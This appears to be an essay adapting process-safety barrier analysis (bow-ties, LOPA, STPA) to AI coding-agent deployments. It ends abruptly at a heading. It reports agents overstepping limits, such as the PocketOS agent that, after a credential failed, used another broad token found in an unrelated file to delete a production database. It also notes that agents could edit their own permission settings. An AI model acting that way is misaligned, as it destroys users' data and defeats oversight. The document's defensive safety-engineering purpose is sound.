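# Telling designed barriers from accidental ones when deploying autonomous agents

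## What makes a barrier designed, and what makes protection accidental

In process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases on oil platforms and in chemical plants, a barrier is something that stands between a hazard and the harm it could do. Examples include a fire wall, or a valve that shuts off a leaking pipe together with the operator who closes it. Engineers try to distinguish barriers they built for a purpose from conditions that merely happen to prevent an accident. The same distinction applies to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model issues commands, uses credentials and changes real computer systems. An agent deployment consists of the model, its instructions, tools, credentials and permissions, and the systems it can change.

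Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's production database and fails because the credential it found happened to have expired. Security staff set the expiry date to limit how long a thief could use a stolen credential, not to prevent deletions. If a colleague had renewed the credential that morning to fix a broken job, the agent would have deleted the database. The failed attempt is therefore very weak evidence that the next one will fail.

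An agent does not necessarily stop when a credential fails. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that runs software for rental businesses, encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent then used a different token with broad permissions and deleted the production database.

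### Whether a barrier needs a purpose

*What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, found no agreed definition of a safety control, and found that safety researchers use "barrier", "defence" and "safeguard" more or less interchangeably. The definitions differ over purpose, among other things.

Some definitions of a barrier mention only its effect. *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces the earliest definition to Taylor, who wrote of "equipment, constructions, or rules that can stop the development of an accident". Taken literally, this includes an expired credential that happens to stop an agent from causing an accident, because the definition doesn't consider why the barrier is there. ARAMIS, a European project on industrial accident risk, likewise defined a barrier as a system element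 that prevents, limits or mitigates a hazardous release.

Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, made purpose part of the definition. A safety barrier can be anything from a single device or human action to a large system of people and equipment, as long as somebody planned it to prevent accidents, control them or reduce their effects. "Planned" here implies that reducing risk is at least one of the barrier's purposes, though it need not be the only one. If it had to be, the definition would exclude the wall of a pipe on an oil platform. The pipe's main function is to carry hydrocarbons from one system to another. Keeping them out of the air is an auxiliary function, though Sklet notes that its failure can be at least as critical as a failure of the main one.

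Two Norwegian documents make purpose part of the definition of a barrier, in slightly different words. In *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum explaining its rules, the offshore regulator Petroleum Safety Authority Norway defines a barrier as "a measure intended to" identify dangerous conditions, stop or influence a sequence of events, or limit damage. DNV GL's *Barrier Management in Operation for the Rig Industry* (2014), a guide for rig owners, describes barriers as measures "established with an explicit purpose", either to keep a hazard from being realised or to mitigate the effects if it is.

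In most cases the three definitions pick out the same things, but they can give different answers when a measure had more than one purpose. Suppose a company keeps its test and production systems in separate cloud accounts, mainly so that the finance department can tell the bills apart, but one engineer also argued at the time that this would stop a mistake in testing from reaching production. If that argument was part of the reason, Sklet would count the separation as a barrier. Under DNV GL's wording, the answer depends on whether anyone made the protective purpose explicit, which in practice probably means writing it down. If billing was the only reason, the separation is not a barrier under any of the three definitions, however well it works.

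For agents, Sklet's version seems more useful because much of what protects a software system serves several purposes. A designed barrier is a measure that someone put in place, at least partly, to prevent, control or limit a specified harm. An incidental condition is a fact about the deployment that blocks or limits a harm, although nobody put it there or maintains it for that purpose. The harm must be specified, just as Sklet ties each barrier to a particular hazard, because a measure designed against one harm may block another only incidentally. If a security team sets a credential to expire so that thieves can't keep using it, the expiry is a designed barrier against thieves but an incidental condition against an agent that deletes databases.

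Intention alone does not distinguish a barrier from everything else that helps prevent accidents. The regulator's earlier definition already contained the word "intended", and *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) reports the objection that it let in almost anything. Companies also intend maintenance, training and audits to make accidents less likely. In the 2017 memorandum, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway complained that people in the industry were calling everything helpful a barrier, which makes it difficult to set performance requirements that anyone can verify. The engineers use three further terms to separate a barrier from the things that support it.

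### An example deployment

For example, a small software team might use a coding agent every day. The agent has shell access, so it can run commands on an engineer's machine. It also has a command-line tool for the team's cloud provider, which lets anyone with the right credential create, change and delete databases. It runs without a sandbox, a closed-off environment that would confine its commands, so it can reach whatever the engineer's account can reach. The harm to avoid is the loss of the production database.

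The team lists four designed safeguards. A safeguard here means anything people count as protection before anyone has shown that it works. The agent has instructions not to touch production. An approval prompt blocks a destructive command until an engineer accepts it. The cloud provider keeps a deleted database for a fixed period before erasing it, so the team can still restore it. There are also backups.

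Two further facts protect the database, though the team arranged neither for that purpose. The agent's workspace, the folder of files it works on, happens to contain no production credentials, and an engineer often happens to be watching the terminal while the agent runs.

Safety engineers often picture layered defences using James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice of cheese and the holes are weaknesses that move and change size over time. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

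Writers on agent security also think in layers. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, sorts defences into an interface layer that filters what reaches the agent, a core layer that protects its memory and tool use, and a runtime layer that monitors what it does. This scheme classifies things people built, so it leaves out the two lucky facts about the example team. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that the field produces safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. Listing more layers will not by itself supply that theory.

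### Function, element and influencing factor

A barrier function is what a barrier must do. Sklet recommends stating it as a verb and a noun, such as "close flow" or "stop engine". For the example deployment, the functions could be "block deletion" and "restore data". DNV GL divides a function into why the barrier is there and how it works. Drilling mud, for example, is there to prevent a well kick, an unwanted flow of fluid into the well, and it works through the pressure of its own weight. Stating the function is useful because "we have an approval prompt" only describes a piece of software, while "block deletion" states what the prompt has to do to succeed.

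Barrier elements are the equipment, software, people and tasks that help carry out the barrier's function. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway sums them up as "Who does what with which equipment" when something goes wrong. In its example, the function is to reduce the pressure in a leaking section of pipe. The push buttons, control logic and valves are technical elements, the control-room operator is an organisational element, and the operator's actions are an operational element.

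The same question applies to the approval prompt. Its technical element is the software that intercepts the command and displays it. The organisational element is the engineer on duty, and the operational element is reading the command, recognising the production database in it and refusing. The prompt blocks a command only if all three work. A team that lists "approval prompt" as one item of software has left out the engineer. The regulator found this omission offshore often enough that it rewrote its memorandum to address it.

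The same engineer may answer the prompt and sometimes watch the terminal, but answering is an assigned task and watching is a habit. If the engineer goes to lunch, the prompt stays open until someone answers it, but the watching stops. Someone who is watching also has very little time to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who reportedly lost that many files to a coding agent.

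A performance-influencing factor makes a barrier work better or worse but does not itself stop an accident. Hauge and Øien give maintenance, training, competence and safety culture as examples, and the regulator adds lighting and fatigue. For the approval prompt, the factors might include how many prompts the engineer has already answered that day and how clearly the display shows which database the command would delete. According to Sklet, a barrier function has a direct and significant effect on the accident, while anything with at most an indirect effect is an influencing factor. Training and audits therefore don't count as barriers, even when a company intends them to prevent accidents.

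The instruction not to touch production is harder to classify. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway holds that a written procedure is not itself a barrier element, only an aid to the people who perform the function. Hauge and Øien partly disagree, and count a procedure as an element when someone needs it there and then to carry out the task, as with a checklist for starting up a subsea well. An agent's instruction fits neither description well, because it is a prohibition addressed to the thing that might cause the accident. It is closer to what Erik Hollnagel, as reported by Sklet, calls an "incorporeal" barrier, which has no physical presence and depends on what the user knows. Rules and guidelines are the standard cases. The approval prompt, by contrast, is what Hollnagel calls a functional barrier, which sets a precondition that someone must meet before the action can go ahead. The analogy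 to a human rule-follower is loose, but it shows that the instruction is weak because it works only through the model's own processing, so whatever makes the model err may also disable the instruction.

### Normal operation and barriers

The 2017 memorandum also divides safety work into two sorts, following two sections of the Norwegian regulations. Section 4 covers choosing safe and robust solutions, so that failures and dangerous situations seldom arise in normal operation. Section 5 covers barriers, which deal with such situations when they arise anyway. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway says plainly that both are needed, because failures will occur however good the normal solution is.

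For the example team, normal operation includes choosing a capable model, writing clear task descriptions and giving the agent a staging database to practise on. These make a stray deletion command less likely but have no effect once the agent has issued one. The approval prompt, the deletion delay and the backups apply after that.

Hauge and Øien would make this division part of the definition of a barrier. They define barriers as "planned measures to regain control", or to limit the consequences once control is lost, and they class anything that acts earlier as inherent safety or a control measure. By that definition, the instruction not to touch production is not a barrier, because it acts before anything has gone wrong. The regulator's text is less clear. Hauge and Øien point out that Section 5 also includes reducing the possibility that failures occur at all, which would make much of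 normal operation count as a barrier.

How a safeguard is classified depends on which event is treated as the loss of control. Sklet gives the example of an automatic shutdown against overpressure in a process plant. The shutdown prevents a leak but only controls the overpressure, so it is preventive if the analysis starts from the leak and protective if it starts from the overpressure. The same applies to agents. If control is lost when the agent issues a deletion command, a read-only credential is a barrier because it blocks a command that has already been issued. If control is lost only when the database is deleted, the credential acts before the loss of control. Either choice is acceptable, but a team has to use one consistently, or two engineers will list different barriers for the same deployment.

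### Designed or not, working or not

None of this shows that a designed barrier works. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, even though the cloud provider, Railway, had built a protection against exactly this mistake. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the agent instead called the programming interface (API) directly, where the same deletion took effect at once with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

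The gap was known. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard, and quoted the API documentation's statement that deletion was permanent.

At PocketOS, an accidental protection failed along with the designed barrier. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found the token in an unrelated file. The token's out-of-the-way location gave some protection against people who had no reason to look there, but not against a program that can search files in seconds.

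Whether a barrier was meant to prevent a harm and whether it does prevent it are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur. In each cell of the table below, the harm is the loss of a production database.

| | Works | Does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A 48-hour deletion delay covers the dashboard and the API alike. The agent deletes the database and an engineer restores it the next morning. | The 48-hour delay covers only the dashboard. The agent calls the API and the database is gone at once, as at PocketOS. |
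| **Not designed** | The only credential that the agent finds has expired, for reasons unconnected with deletion, and the command fails. | The only thing between the agent and a working token is that the token lies in an unrelated file. The agent finds it. |

Each entry applies to one scenario, meaning one path from a cause through the agent's action to the harm. Railway's original delay would have protected against an employee clicking the wrong button, and it belongs in the right-hand column only because the agent took another path.

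Whether a barrier works is also a matter of degree. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. The regulator allows for such cases by asking about three properties: what effect a barrier element has on the course of events, whether it is in place and intact at all times, and whether it withstands conditions somewhat different from those its designers expected. The partial recovery suggests a shortfall in the first or second property, which would have been missed by asking only whether backups existed.

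### Why purpose still matters

An undesigned condition can stop a deletion and a designed barrier can fail to, so protection might be judged by its effect rather than its purpose. Some safety researchers lean this way. Hallowell's notion of a direct control, which Raheemy and colleagues regard as promising, is mostly about effect. The control must reduce exposure to the hazard when people install, verify and use it properly, and must keep working when someone makes an unrelated mistake. Purpose still matters, though, because the first criterion is that the control specifically target the source of danger. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, reserves "barrier" for controls robust and reliable enough to rely on, and calls the supporting ones "safeguards", a narrower use of that word than the one above. Raheemy and colleagues object that the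 institute gives no threshold, so one organisation's barrier may be another's safeguard.

A barrier's purpose matters because it helps a team check whether the barrier will work in the future. A designed barrier has, or at least can have, a stated function, which gives the team a requirement to test. The team can ask whether the deletion delay covers the API and try it on a database that nobody needs. The expired credential has no such requirement, because nobody decided what it should do about deletions.

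When a barrier has a stated purpose, people also know to maintain it. According to Hauge and Øien, operators of an offshore installation test a barrier in service on a schedule, log every override, report safety-critical failures daily, add compensating measures while it is impaired and review its performance once a year. Nobody does any of this for a condition that is not listed as a barrier. When the credential in the opening example becomes valid again, no alarm sounds and no one records that the database has lost its protection.

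The difference is clearest when something changes. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2013) says that good risk management requires staff to understand why the barriers exist and how their own decisions can affect them. In a team that follows this advice, if an engineer proposes switching off the deletion delay because it slows down testing, a colleague will remember what the delay is for and can object. But no one will object when an engineer renews an expired credential, or copies a production credential into the workspace to debug an urgent fault. Both are ordinary good work, so incidental protection can disappear without anyone being negligent.

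This argument is about how organisations behave, and it applies to agents by analogy with offshore drilling. It doesn't imply that every designed barrier protects better than every incidental condition. A deletion delay that nobody has tested since the provider changed its API may offer less protection this week than an expired credential. But the team has a reason to test the delay and a person to ask about it, and if the delay turns out to have a gap, someone can close it, as Railway did.

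## Listing everything that stands between an agent and a harmful action

A team needs a list of its protections before it can sort them into designed and accidental ones. Process-safety engineers usually build this list around a bow-tie diagram. The causes of an accident go on the left, the moment when people lose control goes in the middle, and the consequences go on the right. Barriers are drawn on the lines connecting them.

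*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the British Energy Institute, is a guide to the bow tie method. Its worked example analyses a pipeline of pressurised hydrocarbons in eight steps. The analysts name the hazard and the loss of control, then the consequences, then the causes. They add barriers that act before the loss of control and barriers that act after it. They note what could weaken each barrier and what guards against that, attach supporting details, and review the result.

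A team deploying an AI agent can follow the same steps. But engineers tend to fill in a bow-tie diagram from what they know they built, so it rarely includes accidental barriers. To find those too, the team has to trace the harmful action through the system as it is today.

### Naming the action and its causes

A vague label in the middle of the diagram makes the rest hard to fill in. *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety* (Fiorentini and Marmo, 2018) gives "overflow" as a poor name for a loss of control and "gasoline escape from tank" as a better one. With the better name, analysts can work out the causes and consequences of the escape.

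"Agent error" has the same fault as "overflow". For the small software team, the hazard is a coding agent with shell access on a machine that can be used to administer the production database. The team loses control when the agent submits a command that would delete that database. The consequences are an outage while engineers restore the data and, if they can't, the permanent loss of customer records.

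The team could have put the deletion itself in the middle. Putting the command there instead helps because mostly the same things then stand in its way, whatever made the agent submit it. Most barriers end up to the right of the command. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) note in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper about the guide, that paths to a consequence often have more barriers than paths from a cause.

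There is usually more than one such command, though. The agent could use the cloud provider's command-line tool, call the API directly, or run a setup script that deletes and rebuilds the database. Each route needs its own line in the list, because a barrier on one route may not exist on another. At PocketOS, for example, the deletion delay covered only the dashboard.

The causes come next, and most coding agents have at least four:

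- **Misread instruction.** An engineer asks the agent to clear out old databases, and the agent includes the live one.
- **Wrong environment.** A configuration file points to production while the agent proceeds as if it were in staging.
- **Injected text.** A support ticket or web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction.
- **Flawed plan.** The agent is repairing a faulty table and settles on a plan that starts by deleting the whole database.

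*LLM agents security duality* is useful for checking such a list because the survey sorts threats by source: flaws inside the agent, outside attackers, or the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. Interactions are easy to forget. For example, a cloud tool might default to the production account when a command names no account, which would put the agent in the wrong environment.

Fiorentini and Marmo add that a cause must lead directly to the loss of control, and that a failed barrier is not a cause. "Someone switched off the approval prompt" doesn't belong among the causes on the left of the diagram, because switching off a prompt deletes nothing. A team that lists it there is likely to stop asking why the prompt was off. Fiorentini and Marmo similarly warn that "human error" can hide the real cause. "The model made a mistake" can hide it just as well.

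With the four safeguards that the team already knows about, the bow-tie looks like this:

```
CAUSES                   LOSS OF CONTROL          CONSEQUENCES

Misread instruction --+                        +-- Outage during
Wrong environment ----+  Agent submits a       |   restoration
Injected text --------+--command to delete ----+
Flawed plan ----------+  production            +-- Permanent loss

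of records

  Barrier on the left:         Barriers on the right:
  instruction not to           approval prompt,
  touch production             deletion delay, backups
```

Some of these entries are incomplete. Johnson and colleagues complain that analysts often list a single piece of equipment, such as a shutdown valve, as a barrier, though the valve can't work without a pressure sensor and a controller. An active barrier has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The deletion delay is also incomplete because someone still has to notice that the database is gone, decide to restore it and do so before the delay ends.

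Passive barriers need none of this. Fiorentini and Marmo's examples are dikes and fences, which work just by being there. A missing credential works the same way, since nothing has to detect the agent's attempt. People overlook such conditions partly because they protect the database without producing a prompt or an alert.

### Following the command through the live system

Once the diagram exists, the team takes each route in turn and asks what would stop the agent if it submitted this command now, since last week's answer may be out of date. For the example team, the trace might go as follows.

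The permission settings determine whether the approval prompt appears. The team reads the settings on the engineer's machine, because a policy document only records what they should be. The engineer has allowed the agent to list databases without asking, but not to delete them, so the prompt would appear before a deletion.

Suppose the engineer accepts it by mistake. The cloud tool would use whatever login is saved on the machine, which happens to be the one for the staging account. The command would fail because staging has no database of that name.

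This first obstacle is not enough to show that the database is safe, so the team should assume the agent gets past it and check what else would stop it. The agent could look for another credential. Its workspace contains none, but the agent runs without a sandbox, so the team searches every file that the engineer's account can read. They find a production token in an old deployment script in another folder. The provider's console shows that the token's scope, meaning the actions it permits, includes deletion.

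With that token, the command would reach the production account. The network rules there allow administrative commands only from the company network, but the engineer's laptop is on that network all day. The one remaining obstacle is that the provider won't delete a database that has a copy attached, and an analyst attached one in the spring to run reports on. The agent could detach the copy using the same token.

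The team can learn all this without deleting anything important. Cloud tools can often report which login they would use and whether it has permission for a given action, and the team can try deleting an empty database set up the same way as the real one. Logs, unlike settings, show whether the agent stopped, asked, or looked for another way when a system refused a command in the past. Interviews reveal habits, such as who watches the terminal and who clicks "always allow."

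The trace adapts a practice from process plants, where Johnson and colleagues want regular reviews at which staff ask what condition each barrier is in and whether anyone has switched it off. The trace goes further by asking the same about things that nobody regards as barriers. There seems to be no published measurement of how much such a trace finds in agent deployments. It is needed because design documents alone are not enough. They would not mention the attached copy or the staging login, because nobody chose either of them to protect the database.

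An explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, suggests what can happen when nobody examines conditions like these. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, staff were restarting a reactor in 2014 after replacing its catalyst. Everyone believed the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since, and nobody had retested it. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, which did not lead to explosions "because of special conditions existing at those instances". Leveson leaves open whether Shell had recorded those incidents where the Moerdijk designers could find them.

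### A precedent from industrial cybersecurity

The closest published precedent for such an inventory concerns cyberattacks on oil and gas installations. In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) wanted to know which of the many security measures on a Norwegian installation count as barriers. They began with written requirements from IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, and sorted each into normal operation, barriers or performance-influencing factors. A requirement could fall into more than one class.

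For example, three neighbouring requirements about malware fall into three different categories. Checking a component for malware before use is part of normal operation. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier. Testing and installing updates to that software is an influencing factor.

Øien and colleagues judged that 34 of the 87 requirements in one part of the standard concerned barriers, as did 28 of the 51 in another part. The rest, more than half of the first list and nearly half of the second, dealt only with other things, although a company might easily have called every requirement protection.

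The full method has nine steps, and the first five identify the barriers. The analysts extract requirements from the standards they have chosen, classify them, keep those that concern barriers, turn these into barrier functions and elements, and select the ones relevant to the installation. They then add verifiable performance requirements, adapt them to the different parts of the installation, and check regularly that the barriers meet them. For example, if daily backups should be 90% reliable, staff might check ten from the past two weeks. At most one failure gives a green status, two to four give yellow, and five or more give red. The last step is to meet all the other security requirements.

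Øien and colleagues warn that a definition is not enough to tell barriers from other measures, and that people who understand the measures have to do the sorting. Their own definition, for example, covers measures intended to detect abnormal conditions, prevent them from developing into cyberattacks, and limit the damage from attacks. Read literally, it leaves out a barrier against an agent that has misread an honest instruction, since nobody is attacking. They also class authentication and authorisation as normal operation, so a team that followed them closely would class a narrowly scoped credential the same way, even though it could block a deletion. They regard disputes over classification as less serious than they look, because the company has to follow up every measure in the ninth step anyway.

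The larger problem for an audit of accidental protection is starting from a standard, which lists what people ought to build. An auditor who does this can find that a designed barrier is missing, but will never find a reporting copy that happens to block deletions. Øien and colleagues mention starting from scenarios instead, and observe that the analyst then has to worry about whether the scenarios are complete. The live trace has the same weakness, because it covers only the commands that somebody thought to trace.

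### What developers disclose and what surveys offer

A team may not be able to copy much of its list from what the agent's developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty because the researchers could find no public information.

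Researchers found documentation of sandboxing, or of a separate virtual machine for the agent, for only nine of the 30 agents. They found no documented guardrails for nine agents, some of which may also be in the first group. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had no documented way to do so. Platforms on which companies build their own agents generally left guardrails to the customer. In those cases, a team can at best learn from the developer's documentation which guardrails it could have switched on.

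These numbers measure disclosure, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They wrote "none found" where they saw no public information and "none" where they confirmed that something was absent. This distinction is worth copying, because if a team leaves a line blank both when it has looked for a barrier and when it hasn't, a later reader can't tell which.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only product in the index with information in all eight safety fields. Its entry lists approval for commands and file edits, a limit on which folders the agent can write to, an optional sandbox, and a way for the user to stop the agent at any time. It also mentions a mode in which the agent takes several steps without approval. Even this entry leaves a team with questions about its own machines, such as whether anyone turned the sandbox on.

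One entry in the index describes a protection that looks incidental. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, and Staufer and colleagues write that this creates "a natural sandbox that limits external impact". HubSpot presumably focused on internal data because that is what its customers wanted help with. If so, the protection would shrink as soon as someone connected the agent to an outside service, without anyone removing a barrier.

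Surveys of research on agent security provide longer lists. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and groups the defences into 15 classes, including isolating the agent's commands, controlling access, enforcing policies, detecting unusual behaviour, and having several models check one another. A team can check which of these kinds of defence it has. It will still have to sort what it finds, because the classes also include training the model to behave well, which is normal operation, and regulation and auditing, which are influencing factors. Chu alone assigned the papers to categories, and the list may omit defences that companies use, because it comes from published research.

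Chu also proposes an "agent bill of materials", a record of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour: the model and its version, the system prompt, and the connected tools with their permissions. This record would be a good place to start a trace, though it is not yet a standard. It would not list a token in an old script, because nobody regards that script as part of the agent.

Teams that use a second AI model to review the agent's commands have to decide how to list it. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) faced a similar question at Equinor, the Norwegian energy company. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, they treat an AI system that shuts down equipment itself as a barrier element, and one that helps an operator diagnose a fault as an influencing factor. By the same reasoning, a reviewing model that can block a command is an element, while one that only adds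 a warning to the approval prompt is an influencing factor. They add that companies have to define barrier elements separately for each installation. A general list for agents can likewise suggest what to look for but can't complete the inventory.

### The finished inventory

The example team started with four designed safeguards and two lucky facts. After the trace, its list has twelve entries, shown here roughly in the order they take effect. The marks apply to one harm, the loss of the production database through an agent's command.

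| Entry | Effect | Where the team found it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to touch production | Makes the command less likely | Agent's instruction file | Designed |
| Engineer watching the terminal | May interrupt the agent in time | Interviews | Incidental |
| Approval prompt | Holds the command until an engineer accepts it | Permission settings on the machine | Designed |
| Database name shown clearly in the prompt | Helps the engineer recognise production | Trial on an empty database | Influencing factor |
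| Saved cloud login belongs to staging | Sends the command to the wrong account, where it fails | Cloud tool's report of its login | Incidental |
| No production credential in the workspace | Slows the agent down, but another folder holds a token | File search | Incidental |
| Production account accepts commands only from the company network | Blocks the command if the laptop is elsewhere | Network rules | Incidental (designed against outside thieves) |
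| Reporting copy attached to the database | Blocks deletion until someone detaches the copy | Provider's console and an interview | Incidental |
| Alert when a database disappears | Tells the on-call engineer that there is something to restore | Monitoring settings | Designed |
| Deletion delay | Keeps the deleted database for a fixed period | Provider's settings and API documentation | Designed |
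| Backups | Let the team rebuild the data up to the last copy | Backup logs | Designed |
| Practice restorations | Make recovery quicker and more reliable | Interviews | Influencing factor |

Nobody still on the team had known about the alert. A former colleague had set it up to catch accidental deletions, and it had been sending its messages to that colleague's address. A trace can therefore turn up forgotten designed barriers as well as accidental ones, and the forgotten ones may have faults that nobody knew to fix.

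The twelve entries amount to fewer than twelve barriers, because some are parts of the same barrier. The example team's alert and deletion delay, for instance, both belong to a single function, "restore data". When analysts apply strict rules, they typically keep between one and five barriers on each path from a cause. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 supposed barriers before the loss of control and 32 after it, and warn that such a diagram can convince managers that an accident is impossible. The inventory should be long, because its purpose is to find candidates, but only entries that pass further tests should go on the bow-tie.

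### Harm from parts that work as designed

Some safety researchers object to the bow-tie. Leveson, who developed the main alternative, argues that the bow-tie belongs to a family of tools from a time when most accidents began with a broken component. Engineers who use these tools picture an accident as a chain of failures and put barriers between the links. She argues that in software-heavy systems, more and more accidents come from parts that each work as intended but interact badly.

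Leveson's main example is the reactor explosion at Moerdijk. As the pressure in the reactor rose, an automatic system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. It did this correctly, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded, although Leveson says no protective device had failed.

Something similar can happen with agents. On a bow-tie diagram of the PocketOS deployment, the credential mismatch in staging would look like a barrier that held, but after this refusal the agent turned to another token. The diagram draws each path as a line from cause to consequence, with no obvious way to show that a barrier on one line can send the agent down another.

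Barriers can also weaken one another through the people who operate them. If the team adds prompts for harmless commands, engineers will probably read every prompt less carefully, including any for a harmful command. *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk* (Yang and Haugen, 2014) cites testimony from a shift supervisor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit and that staff habitually ignored most of them.

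Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its model of the system and updates that model from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is wrong. In the matching method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts name the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

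Leveson's best evidence for STPA is a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant. Two experienced teams analysed the same gas-removal system without knowing that it had later had a hydrogen fire. One team used HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts look for deviations from normal operation. It produced 436 recommended actions but missed the problem with a gas supply valve that contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the problem with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is striking, but it comes from one plant, and neither team used a bow-tie. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

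STPA has at least been demonstrated on a tool that uses a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis, treating the model, its checking software and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report that is emailed while errors remain unresolved. The second can happen without any component failing, if the email is sent at the wrong time.

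A team can do all of this and keep its bow-tie diagram. Leveson says her approach extends the older assumptions rather than discarding them, and Yang and Haugen argue that the two complement each other. They used STAMP's control loop to examine how a single barrier's function could fail through missing information, a mistaken picture of the situation, an action at the wrong time, or poor feedback. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) goes further and proposes changing the diagram so that it can represent systems that don't behave like a chain.

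The example team's approval prompt could fail in two ways that the inventory did not show. The prompt might display a command that refers to the database by a variable, so the engineer approves it without seeing which database it means. Or the engineer might take ten minutes to answer, and the agent might treat the silence as a fault and try another route. To address the second problem, the team can add a column to its table for what the agent is likely to do after each refusal. The entry for the staging login would be "searches for another credential, and can find one."

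## The tests a safeguard must pass to count as a barrier

The example team's inventory lists twelve candidates, and the team now has to find out which it can rely on. The strictest tests come from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often a scenario ends in harm by multiplying the frequency of its cause by the chance that each protection fails. This estimate is unreliable if two protections tend to fail together or if one never worked, so LOPA counts only safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers.

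### Five tests

At a minimum, according to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from an American consultancy, a safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable. CCPS has proposed a longer list of seven attributes, and companies may add others. For an agent deployment, most of this comes down to five tests:

1. The safeguard is specific: somebody designed it to prevent or limit the harm in this scenario.
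2. It is effective: when it works as designed, it protects against that harm.
3. It is independent: it still works whatever caused the scenario, and whether or not the other protections in the calculation have failed.
4. It is dependable: it fails no more often than the team claims.
5. It is auditable: the team can check from time to time that all this is still true.

The first test removes the five incidental conditions from the team's list, including the saved login for staging, however often they have helped.

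Effectiveness and dependability are easy to confuse. Sklet distinguishes them with the example of a shutdown valve that leaks internally. The valve may close every time the control room triggers it, which makes it dependable, but still let some of the flow through, which makes it less effective. Similarly, a rule that blocks one spelling of a delete command may block that spelling every time while the agent deletes the database with another.

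Primatech calls independence the key criterion. A safeguard doesn't count if it needs the operator whose error started the scenario to correct it, or if it runs on the power supply whose failure started the scenario. When two safeguards depend on each other, the analyst counts only one, and the cautious choice is the one more likely to fail.

CCPS's list also includes access security, which means making it hard for anyone to change the safeguard by accident or without authority. A safeguard on an agent must also be protected from changes by the agent itself. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when a user permanently approves a type of command, the software saves the rule in a settings file in the project's `.claude` folder. In a mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can write to that folder without asking, so it could edit its own restrictions. Anthropic advises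 using this mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

Process engineers have trouble with these tests too. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a conference paper based on more than 15 years of work with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), describes frequent confusion among analysts, installers, and plant staff.

### Detecting, deciding and acting in time

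Fiorentini and Marmo reject "fire and gas detection" as a barrier because an active barrier must detect, decide and act, and detection is only the first of these steps. The alert in the team's inventory is incomplete in the same way, since it can notify someone that the database is gone but doesn't restore it.

The three steps also have to finish in time. Sklet defines response time as the time between the deviation that should trigger a barrier and the completion of the barrier's function. For the deletion delay, this is the time from when the agent deletes the database to when an engineer has restored it. If the delay is 48 hours, as at Railway, and the agent deletes the database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the provider erases the data at 6 p.m. on Sunday. If nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the engineer is 15 hours too late, even though the delay worked as designed. The alert could have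 prevented this, but it was going to a former colleague.

Fiorentini and Marmo classify barriers by who or what carries out each step. In an automatic shutdown, technology carries out every step. When an alarm sounds in a control room and an operator pushes a button to close a valve, people and technology share the work, so the estimated chance of failure has to account for the operator. Likewise, the estimate for the approval prompt has to account for the engineer.

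### Controls that look after a barrier

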